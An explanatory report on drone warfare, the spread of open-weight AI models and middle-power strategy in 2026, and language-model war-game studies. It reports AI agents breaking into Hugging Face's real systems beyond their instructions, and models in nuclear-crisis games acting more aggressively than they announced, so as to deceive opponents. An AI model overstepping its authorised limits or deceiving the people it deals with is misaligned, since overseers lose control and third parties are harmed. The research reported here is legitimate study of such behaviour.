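The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) found that jamming the radio link was the most effective defence. Both sides also put up wire nets and hunted the pilots. They then introduced drones that trail kilometres of fibre-optic cable and so are immune to jamming. Drones have made movement near the front so dangerous that Russian infantry often advance in twos and threes. Russia took roughly 5,000 square kilometres in 2025, less than 1 per cent of Ukraine. La Región's *El yihadismo bate récords de víctimas en África con drones*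 (October 2026) still described drones as key to slowing the Russian advance.

Russia also attacks Ukrainian cities with one-way drones of Iranian design, often launching hundreds in a night. The table shows how much the defender spends for each dollar the attacker spends, which is Jervis's measure of the offence-defence balance. It assumes a raid by 100 drones at $30,000 each, uses rough prices, and leaves out radars, crews and misses.

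| Defence | Cost to the defender | Per dollar of attack |
|---|---|---|
| One Patriot missile per drone, at $4 million | $400 million | $133 |
| One guided rocket per drone, at $30,000 | $3 million | $1 |
| Two interceptor drones per drone, at $3,000 each | $600,000 | $0.20 |

Ukraine tries to save its Patriots for ballistic missiles, and by late 2025 it was mass-producing interceptor drones. The interceptor drones have to be close to the target's path and fast enough to catch it, so they cannot protect everything. But the attacker's cost advantage depended on the defender's choice of weapon, which the defender could change.

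Human pilots steer most FPVs, although some models can now finish an attack without one. According to the Institute for Economics and Peace, Ukraine's Saker Scout recognises 64 categories of Russian equipment and can strike after losing its radio link. Russia's V2U has no link to an operator once it is in the air, and software running on an onboard Nvidia chip finds and selects the target. Ukrainian intelligence estimated in mid-2025 that Russia was launching 30 to 50 V2Us a day. A full year at the higher rate would be about 18,000 flights, less than 1 per cent of the number of FPVs that Ukraine supplied in 2025.

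### Whether drones favour the attacker

Al Majalla's *Drones Are Destabilizing Global Politics* claims that armed drones played a "dominant, perhaps decisive" role in Libya, Syria, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine, and that they make conflict cheap and tempting. Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) studied the first three of those wars in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* and disagree. They describe air warfare as a contest between hiding and finding. Since the 1970s, sensors and guided weapons have become so effective that a force usually loses whatever the enemy can locate. Aircraft therefore have to avoid radar, and air-defence crews have to move often and transmit briefly. Large drones are slow and rely on a radio link, so they do badly against an opponent skilled at both hiding and finding.

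On this view, drones succeeded where a skilled, well-equipped force used them against a much weaker one. Defence Industry Europe's *Drone warfare* draws the same conclusion from those wars and adds that drones did not reverse a battlefield imbalance or win without ground troops. Azerbaijan fits this pattern, since it was the richer and better-armed side.

The early months of the war in Ukraine supported the sceptics. TB2s destroyed Russian columns in the first weeks, but their strikes became rare once Russia had organised its air defences. *Air Defense and the Limits of Drone Technology* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, July 2022) pointed to this kind of vulnerability to air defences.

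Small drones are harder to reconcile with the sceptics' argument. A defender can shoot down any one of them but may run out of ammunition before the attacker runs out of drones. Drones helped Ukraine hold a long front with fewer soldiers and shells than Russia. Ukraine also used explosive drone boats to drive Russia's fleet from the western Black Sea, though it had almost no navy. But the sceptics are right that skill matters. Ukraine has more than 500 drone manufacturers and constantly changes its designs to keep up with Russian jamming, something few weak states could do.

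Whether drones favour attack also depends on the task. On land they have mostly helped the side holding ground, because an advancing soldier is easier to see than one in a cellar. They help an attacker hit cities, refineries or ships, at least until the defender finds a cheap way to intercept them, but they cannot occupy territory. The same FPV drone can stop an assault or support one, so a neighbour cannot judge a state's intentions from its stock of drones. Jervis thought that states unable to read each other's intentions from their weapons would remain suspicious even where defence was easier.

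### Armed groups

Drones have given armed groups some air power, but governments still have more. JNIM, al-Qaeda's affiliate in the Sahel, carried out fewer than ten armed drone strikes in 2024 and about 80 in 2025, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *AES : comment les djihadistes ont appris à frapper avec des drones* (2026). The group mostly flies modified Chinese camera drones by remote control and drops grenades or mortar bombs from them. A UN sanctions committee found no swarms or fibre-optic drones among the region's jihadist groups. Air attacks by all sides killed 5,980 people in Africa in a recent twelve-month period, about 80 per cent of them in conventional air strikes.

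Colombia's armed forces and police counted 442 attacks with explosive drones between January 2024 and the start of October 2026. These killed 25 people and injured 356, or about one death for every 18 attacks. Official and independent counts all rose from 2024 to 2025, but their totals differ. For 2025 the military counted 158 attacks, while The Guardian's *Drones reshape war in Colombia as deaths and injuries mount* (2026) gives 149 from ACLED and 333 from the defence ministry. The attacks may matter more for intimidating villages and patrols than for the deaths they cause.

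In Myanmar, rebels gained an early lead with drones after the 2021 coup. War on the Rocks reports that the army then copied the rebels and, with Chinese and Russian support, deployed countermeasures and began to regain ground. Neither side now controls the air at low altitude, and the fighting has become deadlier.

### Drones and conflict between states

In Fearon's model, when each side loses less by fighting, fewer settlements are better than war for both. If drones cut each side's losses from 10% of the prize's value to 2%, a bargaining range of 40–60% of the prize shrinks to 48–52%. This might apply to a raid, where an attacker risks only machines, but it does not apply to a ground war like Ukraine's, where drones have made advancing deadlier. Drones should therefore encourage limited strikes more than invasions.

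The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg argues in an interview with Space Daily that governments can use drones in crises where they would not risk a crew. Losing a drone may also provoke less anger than losing a crewed aircraft. His *Wargame of Drones* compares two incidents in 2015. Turkey shot down an apparently Russian drone, and Russia did little. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. But drones do not guarantee restraint. In May 2025 India and Pakistan went from drone attacks to missile strikes on air bases within days.

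Statistical studies have mostly looked at other questions. *Do Armed Drones Counter Terrorism, Or Are They Counterproductive?* uses evidence from eighteen countries. The MIT Center for International Studies summarises its main estimate as 35 per cent fewer terrorist attacks a year after a country obtains armed drones, though the size of the effect varies with the choice of model. This estimate covers violence by armed groups, not wars between states.

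By May 2022, 11 of the 22 states that were definitely operating large armed drones had used them for strikes across a border. This doesn't show that drones make war between states more likely, because many of those strikes were against armed groups, and states that expect to fight have more reason to buy drones. *Who's prone to drone?* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2022) used data from 1994 to 2019 and found that security threats were one of several reasons why countries acquired drones. Azerbaijan ordered its TB2s three months before it attacked, so a simple comparison would show war following the purchase even if Azerbaijan had already decided to fight.

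## Open-weight AI and who holds it in 2026

Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can copy it for almost nothing, whereas every new drone needs another set of motors and batteries. Meta, the American owner of Facebook, used to publish most of the well-known open-weight models. Lambert noted in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (2026) that the ones people discussed in the year to February 2026 all came from China. The leading American developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, keep their best models closed, so customers send requests to the developer's servers and never receive the parameters. How widely AI capability has spread therefore depends on how far open models trail closed ones, and on who has the means to run them.

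### How far open models trail

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025 Epoch AI put the average lag of open models at about three months, according to *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings. In May 2026 it reported that the best open models had trailed by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, since January. Individual models can be further behind. Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, scored 151.6, between the closed models GPT-5 (150.0), which was then eight months old, and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), which was five months old.

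The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has found longer lags. In April, CAISI (2026) tested V4 Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and placed it about eight months behind the frontier, the most capable models of the day. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this newer open model, from another Chinese company, matched a closed model six months older in general ability and one four months older in cyber tasks.

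*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, covers only cyber capability. It gives results for 70 short tasks, such as finding flaws in software, and for longer simulated attacks. In one of these attacks, The Last Ones, a model has to take 32 steps through a company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched models four months older on the short tasks and almost seven months older on The Last Ones. Most of AISI's 2025 measurements had shown a lag of six to ten months.

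| Measured by | Open model | Type of task | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open models since January | General | 4 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Open models | Visual reasoning | About 7 |
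| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 |

The testers used different tasks, so the rows do not form a trend. AISI warned against using its cyber results to draw conclusions about other capabilities or to predict whether open models would repeat the jump in cyber capability that two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made that April. The longer lag that Epoch found in October may mean that open models had not yet repeated it.

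Easy tests can hide how far open models are behind. On three sets of contest mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Mythos Preview, because both got nearly everything right. CAISI also gave them an unpublished test that involved rewriting software tools in another programming language. GLM-5.2 passed 42 per cent of the checks and Mythos Preview passed 80 per cent. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private tests more widely and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Some of that difference may arise because outside companies host the open models for private testing, and a badly configured copy scores worse.

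A model behind the frontier can still be useful or dangerous. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) judges that GLM-5.3 and its rival Kimi K3 can do much of the coding and other work that raised Anthropic's annual recurring revenue above $65 billion. In October Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public, but users had not yet received them.

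### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish its parameters by 27 July. Arena, a service that ranks models, placed it above Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for building the visible part of websites. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) added that K3 ranked above Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in a broader comparison and cost 40 per cent less. Artificial Analysis, another evaluator, ranked K3 third in the world, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to InternetUA's *Китайська модель Kimi K3 від Moonshot AI обвалила акції чипмейкерів США* (2026).

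Investors worried that if cheaper models were good enough, American companies would need fewer expensive chips. The main US index of chip shares lost about 10 per cent that week, its largest weekly fall in over a year. But K3 came out on the Thursday, so it can explain at most the last two days of losses, and the index lost only 1.6 per cent on the Friday. CNA's *Chip stock pullback sparks worries about AI rally strength, leveraged trades* lists other causes, including profit-taking after a steep rise, heavy borrowing by investors and a delay to Google's next model. The Standard's *Korean chip stocks tumble with SK Hynix below US listing price* reports that when Korean chip shares fell again on 28 July, analysts blamed the financing of American data centres as well as Chinese competition.

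Shares in Moonshot's Chinese rivals also fell. Vedomosti's *Китайская модель Kimi K3 обрушила акции мировых ИИ-компаний* (2026) reports drops of 28 per cent for Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, and 16 per cent for MiniMax. Investors seem to have seen K3 as a threat to its competitors in both countries, not simply as a gain for China.

The British and American institutes tested K3 together within a week, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is less alarming than the rankings. In 41 attempts to exploit known flaws in the Chrome browser's code, K3 never managed to run a program of its choice on the target, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. In The Last Ones, a 32-step test, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models.

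K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders and was built with a path for an attacker to follow, so this shows only that K3 can break into small, weakly protected systems. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. TechInformed reports in *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* that Moonshot then published the parameters under its own licence. After that, nobody could recall the copies or monitor their use.

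Axios also reports that K3 may owe much to American technology. Anthropic accuses Moonshot and other Chinese developers of distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, and Chinese companies have smuggled in restricted Nvidia chips. If distillation explains much of K3's quality, the lag could grow once American companies learn to prevent it. A developer that relies on distillation also has no stronger model to copy once it catches up.

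Tighter US safety rules might slow American developers while China advances, and looser rules might allow the release of a dangerous model. Banning Chinese models would protect American companies at home but would not help them keep customers abroad. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the White House has a voluntary scheme for reviewing the cyber risks of closed models, but it reportedly does not cover open ones.

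### The same model in different hands

A state that downloads K3 still needs the hardware to run it. The model's 2.8 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would fill the memory of 20 Nvidia H200 chips, which hold 141 gigabytes apiece. Answering queries would take additional memory. Each further copy running at full speed would need roughly another 20 chips.

Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, reports that in May 2025 the US had about 75 per cent of the world's GPU cluster performance, a measure of the linked chips that train and run AI. China had 15 per cent, leaving about 10 per cent for all other countries combined. These shares may have shifted since. If the US and China each used all of this hardware to run the same open model, the US could run about five copies for every Chinese one.

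Repeated attempts can make up for a weaker model. K3 completed The Last Ones in one attempt out of ten. If each attempt independently had a 10 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 65 per cent after ten attempts and 90 per cent after 22. AISI estimates that one long run with GLM-5.2 costs $46. A small group can therefore afford dozens of attempts, though real defenders might notice the failures, and a large state can afford dozens on each of thousands of targets at once.

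Chips also need electricity and buildings. Armed forces need their own data, because a model that interprets satellite pictures is of little use to an army without satellites. They also need people who can fit AI into planning and supply, and Ukraine's experience with drones suggests that this step is hard to copy. China's policy of "military-civil fusion" is intended to move civilian technology quickly into its armed forces.

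Matan Chorev of the RAND Corporation argues in Homeland Security Newswire's *AI, China, and the New Risks to U.S. Security* that no emerging power has the combination of chips, compute, capital, talent and energy needed to develop frontier AI. He expects the gap between those states and the great powers to grow, but expects the US and China to struggle to turn their lead into dominance because they depend on other countries for materials and markets.

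### Chinese models abroad

On the day Moonshot released K3, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation (WAICO), which will be based in Shanghai. Xi Jinping opened the city's annual AI conference the next day, the first time he had attended. He called AI an "international public good" and promised developing countries 5,000 places on training courses and seminars over five years, as The Straits Times reports in *As the US ups the stakes on AI*.

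The US has its own coalition, Pax Silica, which it launched in December 2025 with 23 partner countries and the European Union to secure supplies of chips, minerals and AI. In August Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted, but not sent, a letter warning 35 governments that they would lose their place in an American-led AI coalition if they also joined the Chinese one. The secretary-general of a governance centre at Shanghai's Fudan University denies that WAICO is a rival bloc and says that rich countries, including the US, may join.

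Low prices have probably done more than diplomacy to spread Chinese models, which usually cost 60 to 90 per cent less than the closed models of OpenAI and Anthropic. On OpenRouter, a service through which developers send requests to many different models, Chinese models handled 1.2 per cent of American companies' traffic in December 2024 and 58 per cent in July 2026. The July figure leaves out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, so it overstates the Chinese share of the whole American market.

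Governments have also backed national models built on Chinese ones. In March 2026 the Japanese company Rakuten launched what was then Japan's largest model, with some government funding. Its configuration files showed that Rakuten had started from DeepSeek V3. Abeja, another Japanese developer with public money, and the team behind Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, both used Alibaba's open model, Qwen. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* gives these examples and warns that an institution able to spread a resource can also ration it. Chinese regulators have begun to draft rules on how companies release and reuse open models.

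Open-weight models give Japan and Singapore real independence. They can run a downloaded model on their own machines, keep their data at home and adapt the model to their own languages. Alibaba cannot switch it off, whereas a foreign supplier of closed models could cut off access at any time. An open alternative also improves a country's bargaining position with American companies, because it can threaten to switch. *Digital swing states*, in the Hindustan Times, makes this point in favour of joint action by countries such as India, France and Japan.

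Open-weight models make countries independent only for the version they already have. If Chinese developers stopped publishing, a country seven months behind the frontier would be nineteen months behind a year later, unless it could improve the model itself. Most of these countries also buy their chips from Nvidia or rent them from American cloud companies, so a state can depend on China for its models and on the US for its hardware. Qin's rivals were less dependent, because they could keep the methods they copied and raise armies from their own land.

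### Closed models and the cut-off of June 2026

Anthropic did not release Claude Mythos Preview to the public. The model could reportedly find and exploit thousands of unknown flaws in software that banks, water systems and communications networks rely on. Anthropic first gave access to selected organisations, then extended it to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Less than two weeks later, in June, the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, its more limited public version, and also made OpenAI restrict the release of GPT-5.6. The government later lifted both sets of restrictions.

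Access matters for defence because a model that can find software flaws for an attacker can also find them for the owner to repair. AISI describes the lag of open models as preparation time, since defenders with the best closed models can act before similar capabilities become available without safeguards. With a lag of six or seven months, a country that loses access to those models for three months loses almost half of that time. It would still receive repairs to widely used programs such as Firefox, but nobody abroad is likely to check the software that runs its tax office or power grid.

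Even shared fixes carry some risk, as Epoch's Firefox result shows. Attackers can learn from a published fix where the flaw was, and cheap models now help them use that information sooner. Countries that install updates slowly are therefore exposed even when someone else has written the fix. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) draws on earlier cyber crises to argue that middle powers do better when they work together.

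Open models can also help defenders. Hugging Face, the company that hosts most published models, used GLM-5.2 when AI agents from OpenAI broke into its systems in July. Its chief executive argues that a system able to stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted by The Next Web, replies that criminals change their methods within a week and hospitals cannot adapt that quickly.

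### Choices for middle powers

States less powerful than the US and China can secure access to advanced AI in several ways, but none is cheap or certain to work. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) suggests specialising in one part of the supply chain or aligning with one of the two. Alignment is fast and brings the most advanced technology, and it can be the most rational choice for a country under military threat. But Chatham House warns that the junior partner has little room for manoeuvre if the superpower's priorities change. The cut-off in June was an example of this risk for US allies.

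Forethought, a research group, looks for ways a country could make cutting off its access to AI damaging for the supplier. The country could host secure data centres for American developers in return for guaranteed access, buy shares in those companies, or adopt their products so widely that the companies would lose a great deal by leaving. Each of these would give the developers a reason to lobby Washington on the country's behalf. These measures would help less if Washington believed national security was at stake.

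The most ambitious proposal is for allied democracies to build frontier models together. In *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, the Carnegie Endowment fellow estimates the cost at about $500 billion over four years. American private investment in AI was $109 billion in 2024 and has grown enormously since, so the sum is conceivable for a group of rich countries. But governments would have to commit it before knowing whether the models would be competitive, and each would be tempted to let the others pay, as states facing Qin and Napoleon were. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues more modestly that no middle power alone can match the US or China, but that together they can preserve some choice between the two.

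### Carnegie's four scenarios

Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, a Carnegie Endowment study, argue that the best strategy depends on how fast the frontier moves and on the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and open or otherwise cheap alternatives. Combining these two variables gives four scenarios. The study defines one of them, Chokepoint World, by fast progress and a large gap. The positions of the other three in the table are inferred from their names, and the last column is inferred from the two variables.

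| Progress | Gap | Scenario | Likely effect on the number of powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Large | Chokepoint World | One leader, or two at most |
| Slow | Large | Tiered Access | Two leaders, with allies ranked by access |
| Fast | Small | Transform or Die | Several at first, then fewer as slow adopters fall behind |
| Slow | Small | Adopt for Advantage | Several, with time for others to join them |

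In Chokepoint World, one company or a small group develops systems that others cannot easily recreate. More compute brings large gains, the developers find ways to block distillation, and American export controls preserve the US lead in chips. The gap between American and Chinese models therefore grows rapidly. The US would have the means and the motive to restrict access, and the order would move towards unipolarity.

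If the gap stays large and progress is slow, the leaders can still ration their best models, but others have more time to catch up or develop something the leaders need. If the gap is small and progress is fast, almost everyone has good models, and the advantage goes to states that can reorganise around them quickly and have the compute to run them at scale. This resembles the Warring States period, when all seven states could copy the same reforms and Qin implemented them most thoroughly. A multipolar order is most likely to last if the gap is small and progress is slow, because a state that adopts late loses less.

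Winter-Levy and his co-authors add that the variables are linked, since growth in compute may both speed up progress and widen the gap. They recommend that middle powers find a position in the supply chain that others cannot do without. This would help in almost every scenario, and would help most in those where AI most threatens middle powers' standing.

Events in 2026 fit more than one of the four. K3's coding results suggest a small gap, and the June restrictions are a brief example of tiered access. The gap also depends on the task. An open model may be a good substitute for ordinary office work or programming, but in July K3 was a poor substitute for breaking into well-built software. It gained full control in none of the 41 trials, while its American rivals did so in about half. A world could therefore be multipolar in the commercial use of AI and still have only one or two states with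 the strongest cyber weapons.

### Who commands the models

Counting states leaves out the companies that develop the models. Segal calls the AI world bipolar, with the US and China dominant, but notes that the leading developers understand their systems better than the governments that regulate them. In the winter of 2025–26, Anthropic and the Pentagon clashed over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk while the US military was using Claude in operations in Iran. The government of the leading AI power thus depended on a supplier whose terms it would not accept. The Chinese state has more influence over its companies, although its interests and theirs can also differ.

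The companies do not fully control their models either. In 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) repeatedly acted outside their developers' instructions. One case was the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened while OpenAI was testing its agents' cyber skills. OpenAI had not meant them to attack a real company.

Sagan feared accidents with nuclear weapons, and AI agents add another cause of accidents because they choose their own steps. If a state's agents broke into a foreign power grid by mistake, the victim would have to judge whether anyone had ordered it, and could not tell a truthful denial from a lie. As with nuclear weapons, more holders mean more chances of an accident, and the developer of an open model is not watching its users for one.

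### Effects on conflict so far

Militaries are already using AI, and competition over it has changed alliances and trade policy. AI agents have broken into real networks. None of this shows that the spread of AI has made war more or less common. The rise in battle deaths after 2021 began before capable open models existed, so those models cannot have started it. States hide their cyber operations, so some effects may have gone unseen.

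Most claims about AI and war in 2026 are still warnings. The Atlantic Council's *Mythos, not the Iran war, is the most significant geopolitical warning* reports that finance officials and central bankers at the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank brought up Mythos in private as often as slow growth or debt. It predicts that the offence-defence balance will tilt sharply towards whoever exploits AI first, in cyberspace and on the battlefield. President Trump said more bluntly in September that "whoever wins AI, wins".

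The test results give these warnings some support, at least for cyber attacks on weak systems. But the simulated networks had no defenders, and the Firefox attacks used flaws that the developers had already fixed. To find out whether AI favours attackers, researchers would need to know how often attacks succeed against organisations that defend themselves with similar models. Hugging Face is the best-known case so far, and it fended off the agents only with considerable effort, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

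## War games played by language models

No group of states has yet run its diplomacy and wars through AI systems of similar strength, so researchers simulate this with war games. They assign a language model to play each state in a crisis, let the models choose actions and often exchange messages, and run the game many times. The results are better evidence about AI advisers and agents than about governments, because a model loses nothing by starting a war in a game.

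### The first simulations

Hua, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *War and Peace (WarAgent)*, had models re-enact the lead-up to both world wars and the Warring States period. The 1914 version had eight countries, each with a written profile of its leadership, forces, resources, history, policy and public mood. In every round, a country could wait, mobilise, declare war, send messages, or negotiate alliances, non-intervention treaties and peace agreements.

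Hua and colleagues simulated each period seven times with GPT-4 and with two weaker models. After six rounds, they compared the simulated alliances, mobilisations and declarations of war with the historical ones, rather than scoring escalation. For 1914, GPT-4 scored 78 out of 100 on alliances and 55 on declarations of war. A general war broke out in every run, although Britain and Germany fought each other in only one of the seven.

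GPT-4 also scored 78 on alliances for the Warring States, but this was measured against a single league of five states, and historians disagree about which states joined the leagues of that period. The researchers did not score the wars, and six rounds are too few to show whether one state would conquer the rest, as Qin did.

A model trained on history books might repeat them, so Hua and colleagues hid the countries' names and altered some facts. When they restored the names and told the models to follow the historical record, all three models scored 97 on alliances, so the disguised version involved more than recitation. But the disguise was thin, since one profile described an island with a large colonial empire and the strongest navy in the world.

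The wording of the instructions had a much larger effect than the strength of the countries. Countries declared war in the first round when the prompt encouraged aggressive action, but none did so in ten rounds when it advised caution. When the researchers cut Germany's army to a third of its size and tripled France's, Germany still entered the war in about the fourth round on average, and France was no more ready to declare war. Relative strength does not cause war in Fearon's model either, but a simpler explanation here is that the numbers had little effect on the language models' decisions.

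Hua and colleagues concluded that a major war was bound to come eventually, but their trials only weakly support this. In three runs with no triggering event, the countries armed and formed alliances but never fought. War followed a naval incident in one run of three, and a clash over the Dardanelles in two of three.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) simulated eight invented nations, named after colours, over 14 turns of one day each. They tested five models, with the same model controlling all eight nations in each simulation. On each turn, a nation could send any number of messages and take up to three of 27 actions, which ranged from trade agreements to cyberattacks and nuclear strikes. Another model described the consequences. Some simulations began after an invasion or a cyberattack, and others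 began with no conflict.

The escalation score was based on the severity of the actions chosen. All five models escalated in some form, often suddenly, and most did so even from the neutral start. The nations tended to build up their forces in response to one another, and in rare cases one used nuclear weapons. Some of the models' written reasons were based on deterrence or the value of striking first. This pattern resembles the security dilemma, except that not every nation was seeking only safety, because the prompts described some as wanting to overturn the existing order.

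*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) used a similar design with six nations, run 90 times, to measure legal and moral risks in the choice of targets. It also gave every nation in a run the same model. Such games represent states with equally good AI, but they cannot show what happens when the states' systems differ in character.

### Nuclear crises between different models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) pitted Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash against each other. In each game, the players led two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, one with more warheads and the other with a larger army. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

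On every turn, both leaders assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's move. Each then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Nine games had no deadline apart from a limit of 40 turns, while twelve had to end within 12 to 20 turns. The wins in the table exclude games in which a model played itself.

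| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Actions that matched the announcement | 72% | 75% | 50% |
| Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 14% | 7% |

At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 per cent of the games. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time. The models never chose any of the eight concessions available to them, even when they were losing.

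All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident, because the game sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one and told only the side that had acted. The opponent therefore could not know that GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action. Sagan feared accidents of this kind, and at least one accidental escalation happened in 86 per cent of the games.

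The same crisis ended differently depending on which models were playing. In a scenario about keeping the trust of allies, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against major cities within 16 turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played the full 40 turns of that scenario without going beyond a warning that nuclear weapons were under consideration. When GPT-5.2 played Claude, Claude responded to its restraint with pressure, and GPT-5.2 lost. If governments relied on such systems, predicting whether they would keep the peace would therefore require knowing how each system responded to an opponent's restraint, as well as whether the systems were equally capable.

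When the stakes were low, Claude mostly did what it had announced. At the middle levels of escalation, which included nuclear threats, 70 per cent of its actions went further than it had announced. Its opponents could see this record but did not adjust to it. In one game with a deadline, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns and then launched several tactical nuclear strikes on the nineteenth. Gemini had just cited GPT-5.2's habit of threatening more than it carried out.

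Payne describes this deception as spontaneous. The models were not told to lie, but they had to give an announcement and an action separately, and one of the two leaders was described in his profile as cunning and unpredictable. That profile partly explains why Gemini talked about using its reputation for unpredictability. Payne replies that each model played both leaders and kept its own style in either role, which is good evidence that the profiles do not explain everything.

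The rules also rewarded escalation. On each turn, the side that chose the more extreme action generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two choices, and a large enough gain won the game. A model that made a concession would therefore usually have lost territory. Threats to destroy cities counted for less until one side had used a nuclear weapon, so the first nuclear use made later threats more effective. Nuclear fighting wore down both sides' forces, but civilian deaths did not affect the score.

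Several scenarios also encouraged nuclear use. In one, the players read that whoever struck first would probably survive and that hesitation meant annihilation. In another, they read that there was a taboo on nuclear weapons but that all options had to be considered. The high rate of nuclear use is therefore weak evidence about what these models would do if millions of deaths counted as a loss. The differences between models are more informative, because all three played under the same rules, though Payne cautions that 21 games are too few for firm statistics. Developers have since released stronger models, which may behave differently.

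### Diplomacy and the treatment of a leader

Payne's crises had only two players, so no coalition could form against the stronger one. Coalitions can form in the board game Diplomacy, where seven powers compete for Europe on a map from before the First World War. Players negotiate in private, then reveal their moves simultaneously. They usually need help to advance, but the rules don't enforce promises.

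In 2022, Meta's researchers built a system that played Diplomacy at a human level, although Rivera and colleagues point out that a separate planning algorithm handled much of the strategy. The game was much harder for general-purpose language models. In *SPIN-Bench* (2025), only three of the models tested could finish a minimal single-player version.

*Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) made the full game of Diplomacy playable for ordinary models. Each tested model played France in 20 games, with three rounds of negotiation before each set of moves. Larger models generally did better. The game rejected between 6 and 14 per cent of orders as invalid, so some apparent betrayals may have been mistakes.

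Other players' relations with a power usually worsened as its army grew. This is the closest these experiments came to balancing, but France's rivals could distrust it without allying against it. OpenAI's o3, however, built a large army and still kept good relations with the other players. A model with that skill might keep its rivals from uniting, as Qin did.

Negotiation may also have held o3 back. Without messages, it beat Kimi K2, an earlier model from the makers of Kimi K3, by an average of 3.1 points. With negotiation, the margin was 0.65 points, which could easily be due to chance. *Democratizing Diplomacy* suggests that o3 was freer to attack when it had made no promises. Kimi K2 may also have been better at talking than at planning.

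### Changing the number of players

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, directly tested the effect of a third power. In each round, every player either attacked or did nothing, and a single attack ended the game. A player did best by attacking while the others did nothing, second best if nobody attacked, third best if everyone attacked, and worst by doing nothing while another player attacked. The game lasted at most ten rounds, but the players did not know the limit.

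Chupilkin then changed one feature at a time. He added a third player, told two players that there were exactly ten rounds, or let two players send public messages. Four models played each version 20 times, for 320 games in all. The last row of the table gives the share of individual players who attacked, calculated from his counts of attackers.

| Games ending in war (%) | Two players | Three players | Two, known end | Two, with messages |
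|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Gemini | 90 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75 | 95 | 100 | 30 |
| Sonnet | 0 | 30 | 100 | 0 |
| All models | 65 | 81.3 | 100 | 42.5 |
| *Players who attacked (%)* | 49.4 | 62.1 | 82.5 | 25.6 |

Part of the rise from 65 to 81.3 per cent occurred because one attack is enough for a war, so adding a player makes war more likely even if nobody becomes more aggressive. If each player independently attacked 40 per cent of the time, war would break out in 64 per cent of two-player games and 78 per cent of three-player games. But the share of players who attacked also rose, by almost 13 percentage points, which this effect cannot explain. In their written reasoning, the models referred more often to the danger that another player would strike first.

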